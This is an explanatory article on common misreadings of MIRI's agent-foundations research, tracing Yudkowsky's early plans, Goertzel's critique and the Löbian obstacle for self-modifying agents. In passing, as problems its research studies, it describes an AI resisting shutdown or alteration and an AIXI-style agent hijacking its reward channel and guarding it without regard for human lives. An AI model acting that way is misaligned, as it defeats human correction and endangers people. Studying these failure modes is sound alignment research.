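# Common misreadings of MIRI's research on highly reliable agents

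## What the program studied and what people have said it was for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tries to prevent disaster from artificial intelligence more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. MIRI says its first goal was to hasten smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that getting such a system to share humane values would be a separate problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. From 2013 to 2018, that research concentrated on mathematics.

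Critics and many supporters of the mathematical work have described its purpose in ways that MIRI's researchers disputed. Some thought it was an attempt to prove the safety of a complete artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that reasons across domains at or above the human level. Others thought it was a plan to write an AGI by hand, or an alternative to machine learning.

### The 2014 agenda

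The program's main statement is a technical report, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). It sets out three challenges in making smarter-than-human AI turn out well. The system must reliably pursue its goals, those goals must be good, and the system must cooperate while its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes.

Highly reliable agent design, or HRAD, is MIRI's name for its work on how agents can reliably pursue goals. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. HRAD seeks theoretical knowledge of how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended, even in situations the programmers never envisioned. The definition doesn't specify a goal, because the aim at this stage is an architecture that people could align with some goal or other. An agent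 could therefore meet the definition while pursuing something terrible.

A separate part of the agenda, value specification, covers choosing the goal. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system told to cure cancer that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects because its instructions left out things people took for granted. The remaining part, error tolerance, is meant for the mistakes designers are expected to make. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown or alteration, and the researchers wanted designs without that incentive. One of their small test problems is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when a button is pressed but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press.

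"Agent foundations" was the name of the whole agenda, though people often use it for HRAD alone. This is likely because MIRI seems to have spent most of its effort on the HRAD topics, as Issawiki's *Agent foundations* suggests. Outside surveys describe the work much as its authors did. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) places HRAD under reliability, the question of how to make an agent that keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes agent foundations as an effort to formalise concepts that are still rather fuzzy, such as intelligence, agency and optimisation.

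Soares and Fallenstein thought that testing alone, however extensive, could not justify trust in a system smarter than its makers. They cite an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary search to make an oscillator. The search turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. No simulation limited to the parts that seemed relevant would have produced that solution. So, besides tests, the two researchers wanted a precise account of the problem that a system has to solve, and a precise account of why the finished system should solve it. Nobody can explain a finished system before one exists, and HRAD therefore concentrates on stating the problem. It has four topics:

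- Realistic world-models: Classical theories of ideal learning place the learner outside its environment, with only a channel of observations between them, whereas a real AI is a piece of the world it studies. Researchers on this topic try to restate the learning problem for an agent inside its environment, and to work out how a goal about, for example, diamonds could refer to the right things in whatever model of physics the agent arrives at.
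- Decision theory: This topic concerns what "the best available action" means for a program that will in fact take only one action, so that every alternative is something it never does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but mutual betrayal leaves both worse off than cooperation, standard causal reasoning recommends betrayal even to two identical programs that must act alike.
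- Logical uncertainty: Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but someone can have the complete plans of an intricate machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. The aim here is a theory of how to assign reasonable probabilities to such facts before working them out.
- Vingean reflection: An AI that builds a successor smarter than itself cannot check in advance everything the successor would do, since if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on more abstract grounds, and agents that reason by formal logic run into trouble here because a sufficiently powerful consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency.

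### Proofs, specifications, learning and toy models

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Take a program *f* that sorts lists of numbers. Its specification could be a relation S(x, y), which holds when the list y contains exactly the numbers in the list x, in ascending order. A proof of correctness then establishes that

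for every list x, S(x, f(x)) holds.

Testing cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many lists and a tester can try only some of them. But the proof covers only what S specifies. If whoever wrote S had required ascending order but forgotten to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, a program that always returns an empty list would pass, and the proof would contain no error. The theorem is also about a mathematical description of the program, so a faulty chip can still produce a wrong answer without making the theorem false.

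Both limits matter far more for an AGI than for a sorting program. Proving that an AGI will act safely would require a specification that captures what people mean by "safely" and a mathematical description of the world good enough to derive the consequences of the AGI's actions. Soares and Fallenstein write that existing techniques could ensure that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that verifying the behaviour of an artificial general in charge of a whole war would be an entirely different problem. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* makes a similar point about any AI that acts autonomously in arbitrary domains, and warns that safety engineering will get much harder if AI algorithms become more opaque to human inspection.

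How opaque a system is depends a good deal on how people made it. A programmer who writes rules by hand chooses each step and can usually explain why it is there. In machine learning, the programmer writes a general procedure that adjusts many numbers, gives it examples or a way of scoring results, and runs it until the results are good enough. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, which is encoded in those numbers and may be very hard for people to read. In the standard example, which Soares and Fallenstein use, directly programming a rule that identifies cats in images is implausibly difficult, but people can specify a system that learns to identify them.

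Every learning system runs on code that somebody wrote, and a program with a hand-designed planner can use a trained image recogniser. Calling an AGI "hand-written" is therefore imprecise unless one specifies which parts are meant.

A toy model is a deliberately simplified setting for studying one difficulty. Physicists use frictionless planes this way without proposing to build one. Soares and Fallenstein point to an example by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, who studied games between programs that can read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about their opponents. The team proved that some of these programs cooperate robustly in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and cannot be exploited. They also wrote a working implementation in the programming language Haskell, but the programs do nothing except play games of this kind.

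### Three claims, each in two forms

The usual descriptions of MIRI's purpose come in bold and modest versions, and people switch between them during an argument. A critic may attack the bold version while a supporter defends the modest one. The table lists the two versions separately.

| | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| The proof claim | MIRI aimed to prove that a whole AGI will behave safely in the world. | MIRI aimed to prove particular properties of an AGI's internal parts. |
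| The hand-coding claim | MIRI aimed to build an AGI whose abilities and values people write out as code, with little or no learning. | MIRI aimed at an AGI whose main reasoning follows algorithms that people designed and understand, with learning inside that frame. |
| The replacement claim | MIRI aimed to develop another way of building AI that would take the place of machine learning. | MIRI thought a safe AGI would need methods that differ in part from the machine learning of the day, and hoped its theory would help people find them. |

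The two forms of the proof claim differ mostly in the specification they need. The strong form needs one that covers the AGI's effects on the world. A separate line of research has an ambition close to this, which *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* lists as "Guaranteed Safe AI", separately from agent foundations. Researchers in that area want to specify safety outcomes rigorously, prove which AI systems achieve them, and train such systems while keeping advanced capabilities. Their plan to train these systems shows that a person can want proofs of safety without wanting hand-written AI.

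In the weak form, the specification has to cover much less. For example, when an AI modifies itself, by rewriting its own program or building a successor, a theorem might establish that the new version keeps the old one's goals without establishing that those goals are good or that the AI has an accurate picture of its surroundings. The prover also need not be a person. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI weighing a dangerous change to itself may need something like formal verification, even if it does most of its reasoning by other means.

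The hand-coding claim is harder to pin down, since "designed and understood by people" covers a wide range. A distinction from Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, helps here. They take it from the MIRI researcher Abram Demski and elaborate it themselves. Building agents from the ground up requires a theory of rationality precise enough to construct some advanced AI whose internal reasoning its operators understand well. Predicting agents requires a theory that gives a rough forecast of what any AI will do, including one with incomprehensible workings. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how the AI system x will act. The builder's theory has to make P(x) true for at least one system, and the forecaster's has to make it true for every system:

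building: ∃x P(x)

predicting: ∀x P(x)

Someone with the builder's aim holds a view at least close to the weak form of the hand-coding claim, but need not propose typing in facts about the world or a list of human values. The forecaster does not need to write an AGI.

The same distinction matters for the replacement claim. A theory that covers every AI system also covers the products of machine learning, and would be a tool for the people who train them. By contrast, Rice and Manheim explicitly allow a builder to set aside mainstream methods and construct the system from the precise theory. That would mean using something other than machine learning for at least one system, but it doesn't require expecting the whole field to switch. The weak form requires even less, since a researcher can believe that current methods lack something essential for safety and look for the missing piece to add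 to them.

### The purpose of a paper, the hope behind a program, and a plan to build

Each of the three claims is about an aim, and an organisation can have both immediate and more distant aims. The immediate purpose of a paper is what its authors try to show, which for Bárász and colleagues was cooperation between programs that can inspect one another. The eventual hope of a research program is the use its members expect the accumulated results to have. *MIRI's Approach*, an essay on the institute's methods, illustrates such a hope with probability theory. It argues that without probability theory, people could probably still have got pretty far in AI, using half-formed substitutes for many of its ideas, but would have found it harder to design highly reliable algorithms. MIRI's researchers tended to believe that similarly large chunks of AI theory were still missing, and they wanted to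 supply them.

Planning to build an AI is a further step, and the institute's tax forms once stated such a plan. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose given on the forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was the institute's early term for an AGI whose effects are reliably good for people.

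Evidence about one of these aims does not transfer easily to another. A paper full of formal logic is good evidence of what its authors could prove in a toy model, but poor evidence that they expected to prove anything about a finished AGI. People who want the same missing theory may disagree about whether to apply it to their own designs, to trained systems, or only to judging what other people build. A mission statement from 2000 cannot settle what two researchers had in mind fourteen years later, although it helps explain why readers who knew the institute's history took the later mathematics for the first stage of a project to build AI.

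Rice and Manheim found that HRAD's proponents had sometimes given more than one argument for it, or had been ambiguous about which they were making. One argument depends on the research producing a theory exact enough to build an agent from. Another, which MIRI staff often made, requires only that the research make people less confused about what agents and reasoning are, even if it produces no precise theory.

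## 2001 to 2010: Early plans to build a Friendly AI with provably correct self-modification

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length account of how to make an AI benevolent. The institute meant to build such an AI itself. The year before, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) had assumed that the way to smarter-than-human intelligence was a "seed AI", a program that improves itself until it can decide what to do next. He proposed 2010 as the target date for finishing the project but would have preferred 2005.

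*Creating Friendly AI* defines Friendliness by how an AI behaves, whatever its internal design. Yudkowsky ruled out designs that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, since they would fail once the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force.

Before turning to trade-offs, he imagined a perfect Friendly AI, which creates zero risk and gives its programmers no reason for anxiety. He offered this as an exercise, like describing perfect software that needs only twenty lines of code, but a reader could easily mistake it for a standard that the real system had to meet. One feature did carry over to the real design. The AI should not need instructions for every possible situation. He illustrated this with a planet where two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties ultimately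 want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would pick whichever side causes fewer.

This already counts against the strong form of the hand-coding claim, in which people write out the AI's values as code. The design chapters include sections on teaching an AI what friendliness is and on layered mistake detection, and no section heading mentions proof. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who later criticised the institute for demanding proof, endorsed the work as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

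### How proof entered the plan

Proof came up repeatedly in 2004 and 2005 on SL4, a mailing list where Yudkowsky discussed his ideas. A May 2004 post, *Re: A conversation on Friendliness* (Metaqualia, 2004), reproduced an exchange in which a participant called James used the phrase "provably safe" but could not see how anyone would make such an implementation.

In October, Yudkowsky raised a puzzle about the Gödel Machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful. The program can even rewrite its proof checker, and it then needs some reason to trust the new one. One suggested repair was a fixed rule that a new checker may accept only what the old one would have accepted. In *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky called this interesting but not good enough for a real seed AI, which he hoped could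 weigh rival foundations of mathematics. He added that he had brought up the Gödel Machine only to make the difficulty clear, and wasn't asking how to patch it. MIRI's researchers would later use toy models in the same way. Elsewhere in the thread, Yudkowsky warned against assuming that a Friendly AI must have a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how desirable they are.

A few months later, in *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) described a technical definition of Friendliness as an "invariant" that people can prove a self-improving AI obeys. An invariant is a property that stays true through every change the AI makes to itself. The AI would do much of the checking. Its designers would encode a model of how it should work and ask it to verify its own code against that model.

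He pointed out that such a proof could be worthless. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent. Suppose someone built a self-improving version and proved that it would always maximise its "reward channel", which the designers pictured as a big green button. The AI might redefine the channel as an internal counter that it could easily increase. The counter would still fit the formal definition, so the theorem would still be true, but it would not help the designers. If everything worked exactly as Hutter specified, the result would be worse, because the AI would arrange everything within its reach to protect its reward, with no regard for human lives.

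Yudkowsky therefore divided the work into four problems:

- Describe a class of invariants that a self-improving AI could provably keep.
- Given one of these invariants, design an AI that proves it will keep it.
- Find a formal procedure for turning a human intention into an invariant.
- Intend something good.

This plan goes beyond the weak form of the proof claim. Yudkowsky wanted a model of the AI that put essentially all of its probability on Friendly outcomes in the world. He also wanted the AI to examine the whole process that had created it, including its programmers' fallible reasoning, and report anything a person would call a mistake. But he did not expect every step to be deductively certain. He suggested a probability of, say, 90% for the link between human intentions and the invariant, and he wanted explicit estimates of how often the transistors would fail. The message is good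 evidence that he hoped for a technical assurance about a whole AI, which would have combined a proof about the program with probabilities about everything the proof left out.

### The argument from independent failures

In another mailing-list message, from September 2005, Yudkowsky explained why he cared so much about proof. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reproduces the passage, which begins with how engineers verify computer chips. No known algorithm could prove a processor design correct by itself within the age of the universe, but people can supply lemmas, intermediate statements that break the problem into manageable parts, and a machine can then check the whole proof.

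A proved result is not certain, because the axioms might be inconsistent. Yudkowsky valued proof because, as long as the axioms are consistent, lengthening a proof from ten steps to ten thousand doesn't make it less reliable, since the additional steps add no independent sources of failure. Consistency isn't quite enough, because consistent axioms can still misdescribe the machine. But that error would also be shared by the whole proof rather than arising separately at each step.

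He then applied this to an AI that rewrites itself. He hoped that proving each rewrite correct would be manageable for an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician. He admitted that this might be as hard as building an AGI, but answered that "we *are* trying to design an AI".

A simple formula shows what is at stake:

chance of no failure = (1 − s)(1 − r)ⁿ

Each self-modification can add its own independent risk of ruining the AI's goals, and all of them can share a single risk, such as an inconsistency in the axioms. If an AI makes 500 self-modifications, each with an independent 1% risk and no shared risk, the chance of no failure is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If there is only a shared risk of 1%, the chance is 99%. To reach 99% with independent risks alone, the designers would have to reduce each one to about one in 50,000.

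Testing seldom gives that sort of confidence about a program that changes in unfamiliar ways. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post, restates the goal as avoiding a significant independent chance of catastrophe at each self-modification. It also suggests that exact proof might be possible because the changes would, at least at first, happen inside a computer chip, which is a highly deterministic environment.

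However, the shared risk could be large. If there is a 40% chance that the designers picked the wrong invariant, then even flawless proofs cannot raise the chance of success above 60%, and the AI will carry any such mistake through all 500 versions. So the argument supports the weak form of the proof claim much better than the strong form.

Another question was how much an AI could do if it acted only on proofs. In *mathematical reasoning*, posted to SL4 that September, Dai (2005) pointed out that cryptographers like himself rely heavily on informal mathematical reasoning. Nobody can prove that their ciphers are computationally hard to break, and many important code-breaking algorithms have no proof of correctness. Dai thought the Gödel Machine had a related flaw. Its initial program makes assumptions about unproved conjectures, and the machine cannot drop an assumption until it proves it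 false, which may never happen. Yudkowsky had already told Dai that he was working on how to extend decision theory to reasoners who don't know all the consequences of their beliefs. This is close to what the 2014 agenda calls logical uncertainty, and it suggests that even in 2005 he did not think a mind could work by deduction alone.

### What the phrases of 2008 referred to

Passages that Yudkowsky wrote in late 2008 probably helped to spread the idea that he wanted a proof of safety. In a blog post that October he used the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI". As MIRI later acknowledged, he didn't explain what he meant, and someone who took it to mean an AI with a complete proof of safety had some excuse. In a comment the same month he wrote of a "Friendly AI that (provably correctly) self-improves", where "provably correctly" at least describes the self-improvement.

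The third comes from his debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. The debate took place on a blog and was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). In an instalment called "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky described several ways a self-improving AI might come about. The one he feared most begins with programmers who only partly understand what they are making. In another, programmers with strong insight into intelligence follow a planned path to a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". He could see no other way to aim narrowly enough to create a Friendly AI.

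That sentence, like the September 2005 argument, is about proving a property of the changes the AI makes to itself. The word "noncatastrophic" also allows for changes that turn out to be mistakes, as long as they aren't ruinous. Still, the passage is strong evidence for the weak form of the hand-coding claim. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI required programmers who design a mind on purpose and understand how it works.

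Yudkowsky did not think programmers should type in what the AI knew. In another instalment, "I Heart Cyc", Hanson defended Douglas Lenat's Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson described Lenat as believing that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, so people should keep entering knowledge until the systems could read and learn for themselves. Yudkowsky answered that this method doesn't get knowledge into a computer at all. He proposed replacing all the English names in a program with meaningless labels to see what it could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc could do little beyond some simple mathematics. He also objected that Cyc had no probabilistic reasoning or decision theory, and no way to sense or act.

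His alternative appears in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a summary of his positions from December 2008. He wrote that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, which includes things like knowing to look for causal structure in the environment. His example was the Bayes net, a network that represents how variables depend on one another and lets a program calculate how evidence about one should change its beliefs about the rest. People would need deep insight to devise an architecture like that, but the AI would use it to learn most facts for itself. An AI designed this way doesn't have to reason only in formal logic. People can prove a theorem about a program that handles probabilities, just as engineers can prove a processor correct without proving anything about the truth of the data it processes.

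Yudkowsky was equally unimpressed by methods that worked without anyone knowing how. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", also part of the debate, he recalled being asked whether he was using neural networks by a man who admired them for solving problems in ways nobody understood. Yudkowsky, who emphatically wasn't using them, replied that not knowing how a program works can't make it work better, and that it is bad not to know how your own AI works. Supporters of the replacement claim can fairly cite this as evidence of his preferences in 2008. But he was objecting to opaque systems, and Bayes nets, which he admired, can also learn from data.

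### Goertzel's criticism and the replies

The institute did not always act on Yudkowsky's standard. In 2008 it and Goertzel's company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that had no proof of safety. Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the institute, though the only research he directed there was OpenCog. The relationship faded after a change of leadership, and by 2010 he reported that the institute's research group was not attempting any practical AGI work.

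That October, Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, set out what he took to be the institute's central belief. People who make progress towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", or something closely analogous, are highly likely to bring the human race to an involuntary end. He had not found a clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together from four ideas:

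- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.
- An AGI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly, in what people call a hard takeoff.
- A hard takeoff will probably end badly unless the AGI has a provably Friendly design.

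Goertzel found the first idea reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He also doubted that anyone could make a provably safe AGI. A proof about a physical computer depends on the current understanding of physics, which physicists revise. No proof can rule out surprises from outside, such as aliens waiting to attack until humanity reaches a certain level of intelligence. And "safety" may be too nebulous to turn into the precise goal that a theorem needs.

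These objections apply mainly to the strong form of the proof claim, and Yudkowsky had raised a version of the last one himself in January 2005. Goertzel then set them aside and asked whether anyone could prove that an AGI would never stray far from its initial goal, given reasonable assumptions about physics and the AGI's surroundings. Such a proof is much closer to what Yudkowsky wanted. Goertzel very much doubted that it was possible, because he suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own theoretical design, GOLEM, might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. He added that it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public. Goertzel's doubt is a serious objection, and neither side had a result that could settle it.

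He preferred to build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers or characters in video games, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. People could then decide whether to continue with much better information. Anyone who accepted the fourth idea on his list would find this reckless, since one of the early systems might take off before the theory was ready.

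Goertzel wrote that his version of the institute's belief summarised, in his own words, what he had often heard and read from people associated with the institute, and that he was quoting nobody in particular. He noted that people rarely explained what "provably" meant, and suggested a moderate reading, in which safety follows from mathematical arguments and assumptions that some responsible party considers reasonable. He wrote the post after receiving many comments on an earlier one about his own AGI project, including several saying that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everyone. He thought that whoever wrote the most extreme comment was probably not directly affiliated with the institute. His post is therefore better evidence of what the institute's followers were saying in 2010 than of what its researchers planned to prove.

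Some of those followers disputed his description on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had founded, in a discussion titled *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea* (2010). One commenter had the impression that Yudkowsky mainly wanted to put off building an AI until people understood morality and human values well enough, and that he cared about proofs chiefly as a way to preserve values through self-modification. The commenter compared this to fixing a bug by finding the conceptual mistake behind it rather than patching the line that seems to be at fault. On this view, Goertzel had mistaken a demand for understanding for a much stronger demand for proof. When shown the "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic" sentence, the commenter answered that the AI would be proving to itself that a change preserved its values, rather than its designers proving that the AI was harmless.

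That reading fits the September 2005 message and the December 2008 passage better than Goertzel's reading does. It fits the January 2005 message less well, because Yudkowsky also hoped there for a formal way to check the invariant against human intentions.

Others in the thread accepted that proof of Friendliness was the ideal but disagreed about how far to pursue it. One argued that a complete proof was infeasible, and that a proof that long would be as likely to contain bugs as the program itself. The same participant still thought AI researchers should move in that direction, because most were taking no precautions.

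None of these commenters was giving the institute's official position. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, took up the wider disagreement in January 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). The dialogue began with points the two men agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course. The institute addressed the word "provably" in 2013, in the article that now preserves Yudkowsky's 2005 argument.

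## 2013 to 2014: What the proofs were about, and the dispute over "provably friendly" AI

In June 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff released a draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. It concerned a hope Yudkowsky had expressed in 2005, that an AI could prove a rewrite of itself correct before carrying it out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most straightforward way to do this doesn't work.

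A tiling agent's way of making decisions leads it to approve the construction of very similar agents with the same goals. Those agents approve others in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor. The draft was about 20,000 words long and most of it requires mathematical training to follow, but its central example is simple.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

A hypothetical agent, A, has a single rule, which is to perform an act only if it has found a proof, in a formal theory T, that the act is safe. T is a set of axioms and rules of inference that is strong enough for arithmetic and precise enough for a computer to check its proofs. "Safe" can mean any property the designers have defined exactly, and the mathematics is the same even if they have defined it badly.

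A now considers building a successor, B, which follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Perhaps B runs on faster hardware. Building B is itself an act, so A needs a proof that it is safe. Let Safe(b) mean that the act b is safe, and let □Safe(b) mean that a proof of Safe(b) exists in T. The natural argument has three steps:

1. B performs an act b only if □Safe(b). A can learn this by reading B's code.
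2. For every act b, if □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
3. Therefore everything B does is safe.

Step 2 causes the problem. A's builders presumably accepted it, since they let A act on proofs in T, but A can use it only if T proves it. Under Löb's theorem, T can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only when T also proves the statement itself. So if T proved step 2 for every act, it would also prove that every act is safe, and A would approve any act, however harmful. If T does not prove step 2, A has to reject B, even though B is exactly as trustworthy as A. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

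A could avoid the problem by checking each of B's future acts, but it would have to know them in advance. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a response to the draft, attributes the difficulty to accepting any judgement another agent might make, rather than a single judgement. If B hands over a finished proof about one act, A can check the proof and perform the act itself. One remedy is therefore to forbid B from acting, which turns it into a theorem-proving assistant. The equivalent for a program that rewrites itself would be to limit which parts of its code it may change.

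### Why Löb's theorem holds

It is strange that a theory cannot trust its own proofs without proving everything, because "what I can prove is true" seems like the least a reasoner could believe about itself. The derivation takes only eight lines. It relies on three facts about any theory of this kind:

- If T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable.
- If T proves that one statement implies another, and proves the former, it proves the latter, and T can itself prove that this is how its proofs work.
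- T proves, for any statement φ, that if φ is provable then it is provable that φ is provable.

Let φ be the statement that some act is safe, and suppose T proves □φ → φ. Sufficiently strong theories can express sentences that refer to themselves, so there is a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". T can then prove each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the construction of ψ
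2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 1
3. □ψ → □□ψ
4. □ψ → □φ, from lines 2 and 3
5. □ψ → φ, from line 4 and the supposition that □φ → φ
6. ψ, from lines 1 and 5
7. □ψ, because T has just proved ψ
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7

No line depends on what the act is, so the same argument works for every act.

None of this is specific to AI either. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives the theorem from these same ingredients and applies it to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on. Those logics become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency and still give a defensible account of how people know and believe things.

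### Trusting weaker theories, and how that runs out

Löb's theorem prevents a theory from showing that its own proofs are reliable, but a stronger theory can show this. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus, for each statement, the axiom "if T₀ proves it, it is true". T₂ adds the same kind of axiom for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because step 2 of its argument now concerns proofs in T₆, and T₇ has the axiom "if T₆ proves it, it is true" for each statement.

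The successor can approve another that uses T₅. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares pointed out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that an agent that starts at T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times. It then reaches T₀ and cannot use the same argument to justify another rewrite. Starting higher only postpones this. An AI that modifies itself 500 times would have to start at T₅₀₀, and each version could prove less than the one before, even though the changes are supposed to improve it.

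The 2013 draft describes two ways to keep the chain going. As *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* summarises them, both are infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive strength. Fallenstein and Soares found another construction more promising than the descending chain. It uses an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory trusts the next only about statements of the form "for every time t, such-and-such is true up to t", where a computer could check the claim for any particular t. "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" is such a claim if the environment is computable.

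They adapted this to an agent that sums rewards over an endless future. The agent gives later rewards less weight, so the part of the future it has not yet examined can add only a small and shrinking amount to the total. It can therefore restate "this future is at least as good as that one" as a claim about finite stretches of time, which has the required form.

A solution also has to avoid the opposite mistake of trusting successors too much. Fallenstein and Soares illustrated this with what they called the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later with its code unchanged. The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed either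 way, so it can wait. It reasons identically at every later moment and never presses the button.

An agent that uses ordinary set theory escapes the procrastination paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. It cannot justify relying on its later self, so it presses the button. Getting around the obstacle can therefore expose an agent to the paradox, and replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically prevent this. Christiano and colleagues had designed a probabilistic system to try to get around the obstacle, and it had almost the same paradox.

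Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he did not show that such agents would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility.

### What the theorems assume

All of these results concern when one reasoner can rely on another's reasoning. Proving a real system safe would require establishing much that the papers assume. For example, Fallenstein and Soares studied an agent that takes suggestions from a clever but untrusted program, the suggester. The suggester proposes an act along with a proof that the act is at least as good as a fallback, such as doing nothing. The agent checks the proof and takes the fallback if the proof fails. They offered this design as one approach to meeting a standard they took from Goertzel,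 an AGI that is probably beneficial and "almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is supposed to make the AGI beneficial, and the check is supposed to prevent it from doing worse than the fallback.

"At least as good" depends on a function that assigns an expected utility to every act after every observation. The agent is simply assumed to have a definition of this function, which contains essentially all of the agent's knowledge about its environment. If the function gave a high score to an act that kills people, the agent could verify a proof and perform the act, and every theorem in the paper would still be true.

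The researchers acknowledged that the setting was unrealistic. Fallenstein and Soares wrote that an agent which reasons about its surroundings through formal logic "is not a realistic assumption". In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the 2013 draft, Yudkowsky explained that he and Herreshoff had used first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, because it comes with many useful tools for reasoning about proofs. First-order logic is a poor fit for most of the world outside a computer chip.

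Yudkowsky also listed problems that the draft leaves unsolved. One is that new information can overturn a probabilistic argument. Logic is monotonic, which means that new information never invalidates a proof, so an agent can accept a proof from a suggester it doesn't trust. With a probabilistic argument, the suggester could present only the evidence in favour of an act and leave out a fact that might reverse the conclusion. Another problem is that a real agent has limited computing power and cannot find the best possible action, but a rule of accepting any action that is good enough seemed too weak to him.

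He said the content of the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", and compared it to working out how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power. Doing that is very far from building Deep Blue, he argued, but someone who cannot describe how to do it is confused about chess and has no hope of designing a program that plays well within real limits. He added that nobody could be sure the paper's puzzles were related to real self-modifying AI in the same way.

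A commenter on the post doubted that it would. The commenter argued that one could equally well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it weighs positions. If there were about ten billion equally plausible models, work on any one of them would almost certainly be wasted, and it might be better to wait until people could see what AGI would look like. Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a paper on how one economy could build another while preserving the prices of whatever people value for its own sake. He wanted a formal starting point so researchers could say exactly where it failed, and he said that listing five important properties the tiling design lacks would be significant progress. He told another commenter that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the Löb problem would bring anyone closer to building a Friendly AI.

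The commenter had a reasonable point about usefulness, and Yudkowsky's answer doesn't show that the chosen model was a good bet. But it does show that he didn't see the paper as the start of certifying an AI, since he would hardly have invited readers to list his design's shortcomings if he had.

### Would a real AI run into the obstacle?

In another LessWrong exchange, a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification argued that MIRI had mistaken the failure of a naive method for a deep problem. Suppose an AI must prove, before replacing the routine that chooses its actions, that from some point on the new routine will always yield more utility. This is probably undecidable for arbitrary routines, meaning that no general procedure could always settle it. But the AI can choose a replacement that is easy to analyse. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world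 into a finite number of groups and record which groups might lead to which others, giving a finite diagram that is easy to prove things about. The student thought MIRI should look to existing research on program analysis before developing "an entire subfield of logic".

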